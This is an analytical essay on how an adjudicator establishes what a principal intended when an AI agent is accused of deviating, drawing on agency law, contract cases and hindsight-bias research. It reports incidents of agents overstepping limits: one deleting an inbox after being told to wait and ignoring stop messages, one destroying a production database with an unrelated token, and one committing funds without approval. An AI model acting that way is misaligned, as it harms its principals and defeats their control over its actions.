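# Establishing what a principal intended when an AI agent is accused of deviating

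## What a deviation claim alleges

A deviation claim alleges that an AI agent's action departed from what its principal intended. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. An agent here is an AI system that goes beyond producing text and takes actions for a principal, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying for a flight. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent similarly, as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards goals that a user has set. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from law and economics, where the principal might be a seller and the agent a broker.

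The adjudicator is whoever decides such a claim, which may be a court, a payment network, an engineer reviewing the logs, or another AI model acting as judge. Any adjudicator needs an account of what the principal intended before comparing the agent's action with it. People usually put that account together after the damage, when they know the outcome.

### The intention that alignment presupposes

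A deviating agent seems not to be *intent aligned*, the term AI safety researchers use for a system that is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this definition in 2018 and used the term for it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition is deliberately narrow and covers the system's motive but not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples in the belief that the employer likes apples is aligned, even though the employer prefers oranges.

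A deviation claim is therefore different from a charge of misalignment. The apples were not what the employer wanted, so the claim succeeds, even though nobody could fault the assistant's motive. An agent that cares nothing for its principal's wishes can also comply for a long time if it never has a reason to do otherwise. A proven deviation is only weak evidence about what the agent was trying to do.

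The definition also assumes that the principal wants something in particular. Christiano acknowledged in 2018 that "what H wants" (H being the human operator) was an even more troublesome phrase than "trying". In the fruit example, there is a fact to find, because the employer preferred oranges before the errand began. Many disputes about agents have no such fact. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder may never have thought about what should happen to a colleague's drafts. If the agent finds some, it has reached a gap, a situation about which the principal had formed no intention when giving the instruction. The principal will have an answer afterwards, probably a sincere one, but may have arrived at it only on seeing the empty folder. Somebody has to decide what should stand in for the missing intention before there is anything to compare the action with.

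It often helps to ask about authorised scope, meaning the actions that the principal's instruction permits, expressly or by implication. Scope is narrower than access, since a password may open every account a company has when the instruction covers only one. Scope can also include actions that the principal later regrets authorising.

### Four allegations in one complaint

A principal who says an agent "didn't do what I wanted" can mean at least four things. Suppose she tells the agent to find a hotel room in Lyon for under €150 a night and to show her the room before paying.

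- The agent pays without showing her the room. It has broken an express instruction.
- It shows her the room, pays once she agrees, and then uses the same card to book a restaurant. Nothing she wrote forbade this, but it went beyond an implied limit.
- It gets the room by telephoning the hotel in a synthetic copy of her voice. She wanted the room, and it chose a means nobody expected.
- It finds a room that meets every condition, she approves it, and the hotel turns out to stand beside a building site. It did as told, with an unwelcome result.

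These cases need different proof. For the payment, the adjudicator needs the text of the instruction and some reason to think it was still in force. The restaurant case requires an argument about what a competent agent should have inferred. The telephone case requires an argument about whether permission for the end included permission for the means. The building site case is not a deviation unless the principal can show that she meant more by her instruction than its literal words.

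Public accounts tend to blur the difference between disobeying an express order and crossing an unstated limit. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* both use the word "rogue", although the first concerns an order to wait and the second a limit that hadn't needed stating.

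### An order to wait

The executive in the first headline is Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, access to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began trashing old mail in bulk. She wrote "Do not do that" from her phone, then told it to stop twice, the second time in capitals, all within about three minutes, while the agent kept running commands. She had to run to the computer to end it.

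Yue explained that the agent had behaved well on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long working history to fit within what the model can handle at once. She said the order to wait was lost in the process. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026). That remark is about who should have known better, and it doesn't change whether the agent deviated. A finding that an agent deviated doesn't settle whether the user, the developer or somebody else should answer for it.

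Of the year's three incidents described here, this one has the fullest record of what the principal intended before the harm. The instruction addressed the exact action the agent took, so if Yue quoted it correctly, there is little room to dispute what Yue intended. It is less clear whether the agent defied Yue. An agent can't defy an instruction that is no longer in its working history, but compaction explains only why the first instruction failed, not why the later messages had no effect. The screenshot doesn't establish whether the model had processed those messages while its commands were running.

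Even with so good a record, the wording of the instruction changed when people retold it. Yue's most widely read post gives it as "confirm before acting", and Ahmed gives it as "Check with me". Both are looser than the sentence Yue quoted when she explained what went wrong. An agent told to confirm before acting may propose a deletion and carry it out once the user says yes. The fuller wording limited the agent to making suggestions until it received a separate order to act. The difference hardly matters here, because the agent neither asked for confirmation nor waited for an order, but it could decide the claim in a closer case.

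### A limit that went without saying

Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to renumber pages, and that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

On that description, the principal stated the task and very little else. The case is still easy because people renumber pages in order to keep using them. The limit on deletion follows from that purpose, and a written ban would have added almost nothing. We can't tell from the description whether the agent chose to delete anything. In its apology, the agent blamed the loss on "carelessness", which would suggest a slip in carrying out the task, but an agent's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted.

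### A means that nobody expected

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The agent hit a mismatch in the login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single command. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

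Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and agrees with Crane that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway has since recovered the data. They disagree about the token. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, did not know that it could delete anything, and complains that Railway offered no way to restrict such tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower kinds existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. An adjudicator of the deviation claim cannot infer what PocketOS had authorised from what the token allowed the agent to do, or from the fact that Railway's system accepted the command.

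PocketOS's task belonged to staging, which already implied that live data was off limits. PocketOS also had written rules, and the one the agent quoted afterwards bans destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git is the software that programmers use to track versions of their code. Crane treats the deletion as a breach of this rule, as did the agent in its "confession", but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Whoever wrote the rule would surely have objected to the loss of a database even more than to the loss of some code history. That is a good argument, but it rests on what the rule implies, not on its wording. It is safer to claim that the agent used means outside its task. Fixing the credentials arguably fell within the task, but destroying a volume to do so did not.

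The three incidents differed greatly in how much the principal had put on record. One principal had given an order that covered the act itself, one had set a rule about something similar, and one had only assigned a task. The verdicts differ much less in certainty, because it is hard to imagine Yue, Baude or Crane wanting what happened. Claims are harder to judge when a sensible principal might have wanted the action, or did want it and changed their mind once it was done.

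### Doing as told

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five everyday jobs and rated the agent after each one on scales from 1 to 5. One job was to draft and send an email to a professor, and all 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without asking. They gave the result an average of 3.70 for success, but their wish that the agent would ask before acting averaged 4.65. On the other four jobs that wish averaged between 2.40 and 2.85, even for checking a final assignment before submission, which the researchers had classed as the job with the highest stakes.

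The researchers call this *delegation regret*, meaning that the user accepts the work but regrets that the agent went ahead with it. They interpret this as a sign that people tolerate imperfect output more readily than unauthorised action. The ratings fit that interpretation, but the email also had the lowest success score of the five jobs, so quality may explain part of the discontent. The jobs also differed in too many ways for the study to isolate what set the email apart.

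The word "unauthorised" is open to question here, because the researchers set the task as drafting *and sending* the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it once it was written, but still thought something should have stopped it, because there might have been context to add or leave out. An adjudicator who goes by the ratings will find that the agent overstepped in all 20 sessions. One who goes by the instruction may find that the agent did as it was told, or that an instruction to send an email to a professor implies a last look at the draft. The students also gave their ratings after the email had been sent, so the ratings can't show that they would have asked for a pause beforehand.

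### How common the complaints are

Mittal, Neville and colleagues compiled the largest collection of such complaints for *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026). They gathered 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to select those in which a user described an agent mishandling a task entrusted to it. They excluded general complaints and cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the work, which left 4,367 posts containing 6,623 separate failures. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, six of which bear directly on deviation. The last column below, which is not part of their taxonomy, roughly matches those six to the four allegations.

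| What the user reports | Failures | Share of all failures | Nearest allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% | Express instruction |
| It departed from the agreed or expected plan | 763 | 11.5% | Express instruction or unexpected means |
| It did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% | Implied limit |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% | Implied limit |
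| It achieved apparent success and missed the purpose | 127 | 1.9% | As told, unwelcome result |
| It made an unexpected plan | 117 | 1.8% | Unexpected means |

Together these make up about 40% of the failures. In much of the rest, agents waste time and money or misreport what they have done.

None of this measures how often agents deviate. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and Mittal and colleagues warn against reading the shares as prevalence. They also surveyed 73 experienced users and found that how often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many of those users had experienced it. Users also recalled failures poorly without prompting. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure when asked about a time an agent had let them down, but after they read written scenarios, each of the 23 categories was reported by at least one user.

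The bigger limitation for an adjudicator is that the posts give only the user's side. The study defines a failure as a departure from the expectations of the user, who is also the person reporting it. Nobody checked the 863 ignored instructions against what the users had typed. Wang and colleagues, who worked from 695 incidents in two public databases, also measure against the user's understanding in their category "boundary violation", which covers agents that went beyond what users understood they had delegated. This is reasonable in research on what frustrates people, but in a dispute the user's understanding is what has to be proved.

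To judge a claim, the adjudicator therefore first decides whose understanding counts, and as of what moment, without letting knowledge of the outcome influence the answer. The adjudicator then reads the instruction in context, questions the principal and the agent, and estimates how likely each reading was. If the principal had formed no intention, the adjudicator has to apply a default rule. It is worth asking whether the agent misread or disregarded its instruction only after these steps. Much of this is easier if the parties recorded the intention beforehand, as an example that follows a disputed purchase from complaint to finding will show.

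## Choosing whose understanding counts, and at what moment

Suppose an employer who privately prefers oranges has eaten an apple at lunch every day this month and tells an assistant, "Get me some fruit." The assistant buys apples, as almost anyone would. The assistant deviated if the standard is the employer's private preference, but did nothing outside the job under the test that American law applies to human agents. Because the same facts lead to opposite verdicts, an adjudicator who picks the standard after hearing the complaint can also pick the verdict.

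### Four standards

An adjudicator could go by what the principal privately meant, since the errand and the money are hers and this standard most closely matches intent alignment. But it holds an agent responsible for thoughts that nobody communicated to it. If a user types "book the 9th" while thinking of the 19th, an agent that books the 9th has deviated under this standard. The principal is also the only witness to what she was thinking, and she gives her account after learning what the mistake cost.

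Judging an instruction by what it would convey to a reasonable reader avoids both problems, because anyone can check the words. It fails when the principal and the agent share a meaning that outsiders don't know. For example, a developer might always call her company's live server "the sandbox", a word other programmers use for a place to experiment safely, and her agent might have this in its notes. If she tells the agent to leave the sandbox alone and it changes the live server, a stranger who read the instruction would see nothing wrong.

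Judging an agent by its own understanding is fair in one respect, because nobody can follow an instruction except as they understand it. But if that is the only test, it excuses every sincere misreading, however silly. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes the American case of Leonard v. Pepsico (2000), in which a teenager sued for a Harrier jet because a Pepsi commercial had seemed to offer one for reward points. The court held that no objective person could have taken the commercial as a real offer. A shopping agent might sincerely take it literally, and would be excused if only its own understanding counted.

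Another standard is what the principal would want on reflection, with better information and more time. People give instructions carelessly, and most would rather have an agent that catches a slip than one that carries it out. The standard is harder to apply when the principal meant the instruction. Suppose a user tells an agent to sell her shares today, and the agent holds them because it predicts that she'll regret selling. She is grateful if the price rises, but if it falls, she has lost money because the agent disobeyed a clear order. The standard can be used to support either verdict on the agent, because it sets no cutoff date for the information that counts, so anything she learns later can affect the judgment. It is more useful for filling gaps in instructions, where it doesn't override anything the principal said.

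Courts have mostly settled on a mixture of the reasonable reader and the listener's actual understanding.

### A contract that one side may not have intended

Charles Embry ran the sample department of a dry goods wholesaler under a written contract that expired on 15 December 1903. His dispute with the company reached the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co* (1907). Embry testified that eight days after the contract expired, he told the company's president, McKittrick, that he would quit immediately unless he got another year. McKittrick asked how the department was getting along, then said "Go ahead, you're all right" and told Embry to get his salesmen out and not worry. Embry stayed, and the company dismissed him from 1 March. McKittrick, however, said he had been preparing for a stockholders' meeting and had told Embry to come back later.

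The trial judge instructed the jury that even if Embry's version of the conversation was true, there was a contract only if both men had intended one. Embry lost and appealed, and the Missouri Court of Appeals held that the instruction was wrong. According to LegalFly's *Case Summary Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co*, there was a contract if a reasonable person would have taken McKittrick's words as a renewal and Embry did take them that way, whatever McKittrick's private purpose. Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract. Rane writes that the company "was held to its promise", which goes slightly too far, because the appeal court sent the case back with the question of which man was telling the truth about the conversation still undecided.

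The second part of the test matters too, because an employee who knew that McKittrick was putting him off could not have relied on the words to claim a year's salary.

A principal who types "yes, go ahead" to an agent's question while thinking about something else is in much the same position as McKittrick was. The comparison is imperfect because the objective theory protects people who rely on what they hear. Embry had only a few days left before January to look for another job, whereas an AI agent gives up nothing by believing its instructions. A hotel that takes the agent's booking may rely on those instructions, and so may a developer who has to pay for mistakes, but between a principal and her own software, the main reason to use the objective theory is that outward conduct is the available evidence of intent. Gervais and Nay make that argument about contracts generally in *The Phantom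 Agent*, where they say the law goes by outward conduct because courts have no access to private intent. That seems a good enough reason to start from the principal's words, but not to ignore her private meaning when the agent knew it.

### When the two sides meant different things

American contract law has a rule for this situation in section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners. Courts aren't obliged to follow it but often do. As Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces the section, it works like this:

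- If both sides attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning prevails, whatever an outsider would have thought.
- If they attached different meanings, one side's meaning prevails if the other side knew of it, or had reason to know of it, while the first side neither knew nor had reason to know of any different meaning.
- Otherwise neither side's meaning binds the other, and there may be no agreement at all.

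The sandbox case is now easy, because the developer and the agent understood the words the same way. The booking for the 9th depends on what the agent had reason to know. What the user privately meant can prevail over the date in her message if the agent had her calendar open and it showed a conference on the 19th, but not if the agent had only the message.

Rane's example of a tie is the English case of Raffles v. Wichelhaus (1864). Two traders agreed on a cargo of cotton arriving on a ship called Peerless, but there were two ships of that name, and each trader said he had meant a different one. The court refused to enforce the contract. A deviation claim can't be resolved as neatly, because the agent has already acted and someone has to bear the loss. The adjudicator can still find that the principal hasn't proved a deviation.

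Section 201 also limits the inquiry to what each side knew or had reason to know when they made the agreement. That point is too early for an agent that works for hours after getting its instruction.

### What the agent reasonably understood when it acted

Agency law uses the agent's reasonable understanding at a later moment, "when the agent determines how to act". That understanding determines the scope of the agent's actual authority under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) quotes in full. The authority covers what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives.

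An agent's interpretation of an instruction is reasonable only if it follows what the agent knows the principal meant. If the agent doesn't know what the principal meant, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the instruction in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal.

In one of Open Casebook's very easy examples, a driver taking a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but may not sell the principal's house. In a harder one, Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for first-edition gaming books, and the seller, an old enemy from school, slips in a clause sending Paul's unrelated claims over childhood bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign a purchase agreement but not this one, because nobody would think that wanting to own some books included giving up a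 lawsuit. AI agents that click through terms of service will often face this problem.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of sending a document by overnight mail. The principal allows up to $100 and wants it delivered by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service $75. An agent with reason to doubt the Postal Service would probably act reasonably by choosing UPS. If it spends $150, it exceeds its authority, and a human agent might have to pay the extra $50.

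Now suppose the UPS van breaks down and the document arrives at noon. The breakdown doesn't reduce the agent's authority, because the agent had no information about it when it chose. Likewise, the agent that spent $150 wouldn't gain authority if its document arrived early and won the principal a contract. Authority is supposed to guide the agent while it is deciding, and a limit that depended on the result couldn't do that, because the agent wouldn't know the limit until after it had acted.

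If the chosen moment is when the agent decides to act, events between the instruction and the act also count. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a principal can revoke authority by telling the agent, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. Authority also ends if circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Yue's messages telling OpenClaw to stop would have ended any authority it had as soon as it had notice of them, though her original order had already ruled out the deletions.

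A long task contains many decisions, so the adjudicator needs to establish when the agent made the disputed one. In the PocketOS case, that was the decision to delete a storage volume. Whether the agent was right to start work on the credentials earlier is a separate question.

### Whose mind counts when programs trade

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, nobody was watching when the disputed contracts were formed. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by algorithm. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's program sold Ether for Bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades when it found out, and B2C2 sued.

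Quoine's defence was unilateral mistake, which can sometimes release a party that contracts under a serious mistake if the other side knew of it. But the programs had made the contracts without any human knowing about them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It chose the programmer who had written B2C2's software. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority reasoned that an algorithm of this kind generally does only what its programmer set it to do. The question was whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that mistake. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges found for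 B2C2.

The trial court considered the programmer's state of mind only at the time of writing the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the appeal court extended this period up to when the contract was formed. Under the narrower rule, a programmer could learn of a flaw after launch and leave the program running to profit from it, and that knowledge would not count against them.

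The programmer's knowledge counted only if he had it by the time the contracts formed. On the morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", and Quoine relied on the email as proof of knowledge. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the email showed at most what he thought once he knew of the trades, which was too late. Asia Law Network infers from the same email that he probably hadn't planned to exploit a breakdown, since he wrote urgently to the exchange about one. The two uses are compatible, because a document written after the contracts formed can still be evidence of an earlier state of mind, even if knowledge acquired by then no longer counts.

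In a deviation claim, fixing the moment at which intent is judged excludes what people learned later, but not all the evidence they produced later. A model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts sensibly says that jurors may treat the parties' conduct after they made a contract as significant evidence of what they intended, provided it came before they discovered their disagreement. By the same reasoning, a principal who looked over an agent's first ten bookings and carried on as normal has given better evidence of her intentions than one who describes them after the eleventh went wrong.

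The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented on whether equity, the branch of law that can set aside a contract on grounds of fairness, should undo the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of them. Such a trader would have seen at once from the price, 250 times the market price, that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach doesn't transfer easily to AI agents. The majority examined the programmer because the program would do only what he had set it to do, whereas the developers of a language model have formed no view about most of the things it will do for its users. The nearest equivalent to the programmer is probably the user, from the time she gives the instruction until the agent acts. Mance's question is easier to apply to agents because it doesn't require any human to have had the particular transaction in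 mind. But he was dissenting, and the case concerned what one trader knew about another's mistake, with neither side claiming that its own software had disobeyed it.

### Is there such a thing as a reasonable AI agent?

Strictly speaking, none of this agency law applies to software, so the proposals for AI borrow its standards by analogy. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, writes that a computer program cannot be an agent in law even when it serves as an intermediary. Riedl and Desai add that human agents behave partly because they can face penalties, which software can't.

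Rane makes the broadest proposal, that AI researchers should make the behaviour of a reasonable person an explicit target and test models against it, because courts already judge human conduct that way in contract and tort. Riedl and Desai concentrate on authority. They compare implied authority with a familiar problem in computer science, that no one can write an objective for an AI system that rules out every unwanted action. Their example is an agent that buys groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu. "Get the best price" is a sensible implied term, but it leaves open whether the agent should pay a great deal for eggs or buy none.

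Gervais and Nay argue that courts have always used intent to allocate responsibility, and can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without deciding whether it has a mind. They also think that a principal who gives a broad mandate should bear more of the risk of how the agent uses it. In one of their experiments, an agent had to build server software while the environment kept breaking. It never changed its goal in 50 trials, but it often changed its approach completely. In another, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences and regularly invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions. The tests covered only two artificial tasks, and an AI coding agent ran most of the work. The results still suggest that when an agent keeps its goal but improvises the means, disputes will mostly be about the means.

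Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a real case in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Yao would have a court examine the log of that step to determine whether there was a human objective, whether a chain of sub-goals or actions connects it to the step, whether the step fell within the permissions granted, and whether it crossed into something risky, such as a large payment, without confirmation. On this test, the sponsorship was an unauthorised means to an authorised end. However, the permissions granted can be a poor guide, as with PocketOS's token.

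In cases like Heyneman's, Yao would often put liability on the developer, while Gervais and Nay would put more of the risk on the principal. Much of this apparent disagreement goes away once actual authority is separated from apparent authority, which depends on what a third party reasonably believes because of something the principal did. If Heyneman had presented the agent to the organisers as his representative, they might have been able to hold him to the deal even though he had never authorised it. An agent can bind its principal and deviate in the same act, because a claim of deviation concerns only actual authority.

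The obvious objection to all these proposals is that nobody knows what a reasonable AI agent is. Judges and jurors can imagine themselves in the place of an employee, customer or driver because they have been one, but they have never been a language model. They also can't find the answer by measuring what most agents do because, as Rane points out, the reasonable person is not the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. If agents routinely lie about their budgets in negotiations, that doesn't mean a principal who asked for a low price authorised lying.

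Yao avoids the difficulty by applying the test of reasonableness to the agent's design. An agent meets Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard if its design includes confirmation before high-risk actions, signals of uncertainty, periodic checks against the user's goals, and logs that nobody can alter undetected. A court can verify these features without judging any output. This helps in deciding whether a developer took enough care, although Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that users may get into the habit of clicking through confirmations. The standard doesn't help much in deciding what an instruction meant, because the presence or absence of these features doesn't establish whether the agent understood it correctly.

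For that narrower question, the objection is weaker than it looks. The principal wrote the instruction in ordinary language, and the adjudicator can ask what a competent human assistant would have understood from it, given everything the agent had been told. This is close to what section 2.02 already requires, and the adjudicator doesn't need a theory of how a machine reasons. A reading is then reasonable if such an assistant could have adopted it knowing what the agent knew when it acted.

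I think Yue's agent failed to follow her order to wait, even though its software had dropped the order during compaction. On a very narrow view of the agent's position, it was blameless. But a human assistant who forgets an order has still had notice of it, and we would say that the assistant failed to follow it. I see no reason for a more lenient rule for software, since Yue had done her part by giving the order.

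The objection does have force where an agent's abilities are very different from a person's. An agent may have access to 8,000 old emails, one of which says that the principal never flies with a certain airline. No human assistant would have found that line before booking, but the agent could have searched for it in seconds. Whether the agent had "notice" of the email is an open question, and we can't answer it by comparing the agent to a human assistant.

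### Approval after the event

A principal can adopt an unauthorised act after learning of it. Lawyers call this ratification, and it gives the act the same legal effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Ratification changes who is bound, but not what the agent was entitled to believe when it acted.

The agent that found a hotel in Lyon then booked a restaurant with the same card. If the principal hears about the booking, is pleased and tells the restaurant to expect her, she has ratified it and owes for the dinner. The agent still had no authority when it made the booking. An engineer who counts the agent's deviations should include this one, because another principal might not want the booking. A refusal to ratify doesn't prove that the agent lacked authority either, since a principal can reject an act that she had plainly authorised.

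Ratification generally requires that the principal know the material facts, and she may know only what the agent included in its summary. It also requires something like a free choice. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay for the sponsorship, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. It would be odd to treat that payment as approval of a deal for 24,000 francs.

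However, approval can matter for later acts. Contract law gives great weight to a pattern of performance that the other side has accepted without objection. If the principal accepts a restaurant booking on each of three trips, the agent has some reason to think that a fourth is part of the job, although the first was still unauthorised.

### Principals who want different things

Many commercial agents take instructions from more than one party. An operator, the business that builds a product on an AI model, usually writes standing instructions that the user never sees. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase still meets the user's request as worded.

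We can't judge whether this agent deviated until we say whose intention we mean. It did what the operator wanted, but it deviated from what the user wanted if a reasonable person in its position would have understood that she preferred to pay less for the same thing, as one clearly would have. Both findings can be true, and an adjudicator who tries to merge them into one "intended" outcome will favour whichever party wrote more down.

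Under the Restatement of Agency, a human agent who acts for several principals in a transaction between them must deal fairly and in good faith with each, tell each about the others, and disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. These rules don't rank the principals, but disclosure affects whose meaning prevails because it changes what each of them had reason to know. A user who has read that a shopping assistant searches only partner shops can't reasonably take "cheapest" to mean cheapest anywhere. If that limit is in a hidden prompt, the reasoning of section 201 favours her meaning over the operator's, because the operator knew about the limit and could easily guess what she would assume.

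Some conflicts are less sinister. A bank's agent that refuses to transfer more than a fixed sum may frustrate a customer without exceeding any authority she gave it. If it promptly tells her it has refused, she can make the transfer another way. An agent that sends a smaller sum without telling her has a much worse defence, even though it was following the same rule.

Instructions can also change when one agent passes work to another. The Restatement calls the second agent a subagent, and makes the agent that appointed it responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Suppose the user in Lyon tells her agent to show her the room before paying, and the agent tells a second one simply to book the room. The second agent pays, which is reasonable given the message it received. The adjudicator has to go back to what the user told the first agent, because that agent left out her condition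 when it passed on the task.

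## Keeping knowledge of the outcome from distorting the verdict

Under agency law, the adjudicator judges an agent by what it reasonably understood when it decided how to act. But the adjudicator usually knows how things turned out and can't forget it. Suppose a manager tells an agent to delete the old drafts of a report. The agent keeps the newest file and deletes the eleven earlier ones. If nobody misses them, the manager will think the agent did its job. But if the ninth draft held the only copy of a chart that a client needs on Monday, she may say that "old drafts" obviously didn't cover a file with unique material, and that any careful assistant would have looked inside first.

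Either complaint could be right, but knowing about the loss makes both sound stronger than they are. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was because we know it happened, can distort the first. It makes the reading that would have prevented the harm look like the only sensible one. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, can distort the second. Someone can accept that the chance of losing anything important was 2% and still think the agent was careless because the chart is gone.

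### How much the ending changes people's judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the first experiments on hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a different ending, presented as the true one. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons across the events and groups, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was greatest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which is a problem for deviation claims because they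 often follow surprising accidents.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that the British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who read that the British won rated this detail's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. The same can happen with an instruction. If the manager had added, as small talk, that the client was fussy about charts, the remark would look like a warning after the loss.

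In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to guess how other students, who didn't know the ending, had answered. Students who knew the ending gave it a probability 8.7 points higher, on average, than students who made the same guess without knowing it. An adjudicator similarly has to work out what a competent assistant would have understood at the time.

Later research mostly supports the effect, though not uniformly. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The first covered 122 studies and concluded that the bias occurs under some conditions, and the second used 95 studies to examine what strengthens or weakens it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments. Chen and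 colleagues found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people in 2021, but a 2024 attempt found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original has low replicability. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size varies too much for an adjudicator to correct a verdict by subtracting a standard amount.

The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told the man died. They knew everything relevant that the physician had known,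 so the outcome should not have affected their ratings.

Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where participants could not blame a loss on something the decision maker had missed, as the students might have done with the physician. In one, a man gives up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his thinking at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

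Only 20 students took part in the first experiment, and each rated both endings. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one ending, as an adjudicator does. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome shouldn't count, so the outcome may influence even an adjudicator who sincerely believes it shouldn't.

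### Whether the agent should have asked first

Deciding many claims requires judging whether an agent should have checked with its principal before acting. That depends on how likely harm seemed, how bad it would have been and how much trouble asking would have caused. American courts weigh precautions in negligence cases in much the same way, using a formula from Judge Learned Hand. If a precaution imposes a burden B, and without it there is a probability P of a loss L, omitting it is careless when B < P × L.

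Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply this formula after an accident. They asked 76 Stanford students to consider a city deciding whether to pay an operator for its new drawbridge through the winter, when no ships passed. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cause $1 million in damage, so the expense was justified only if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10%.

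One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood. Six of the 25 (24%) would have hired the operator. Another group heard nearly the same evidence, from the same actors, as jurors in a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery. Fifteen of these 26 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring an operator, although the judge had told them to use only the information available when the city decided.

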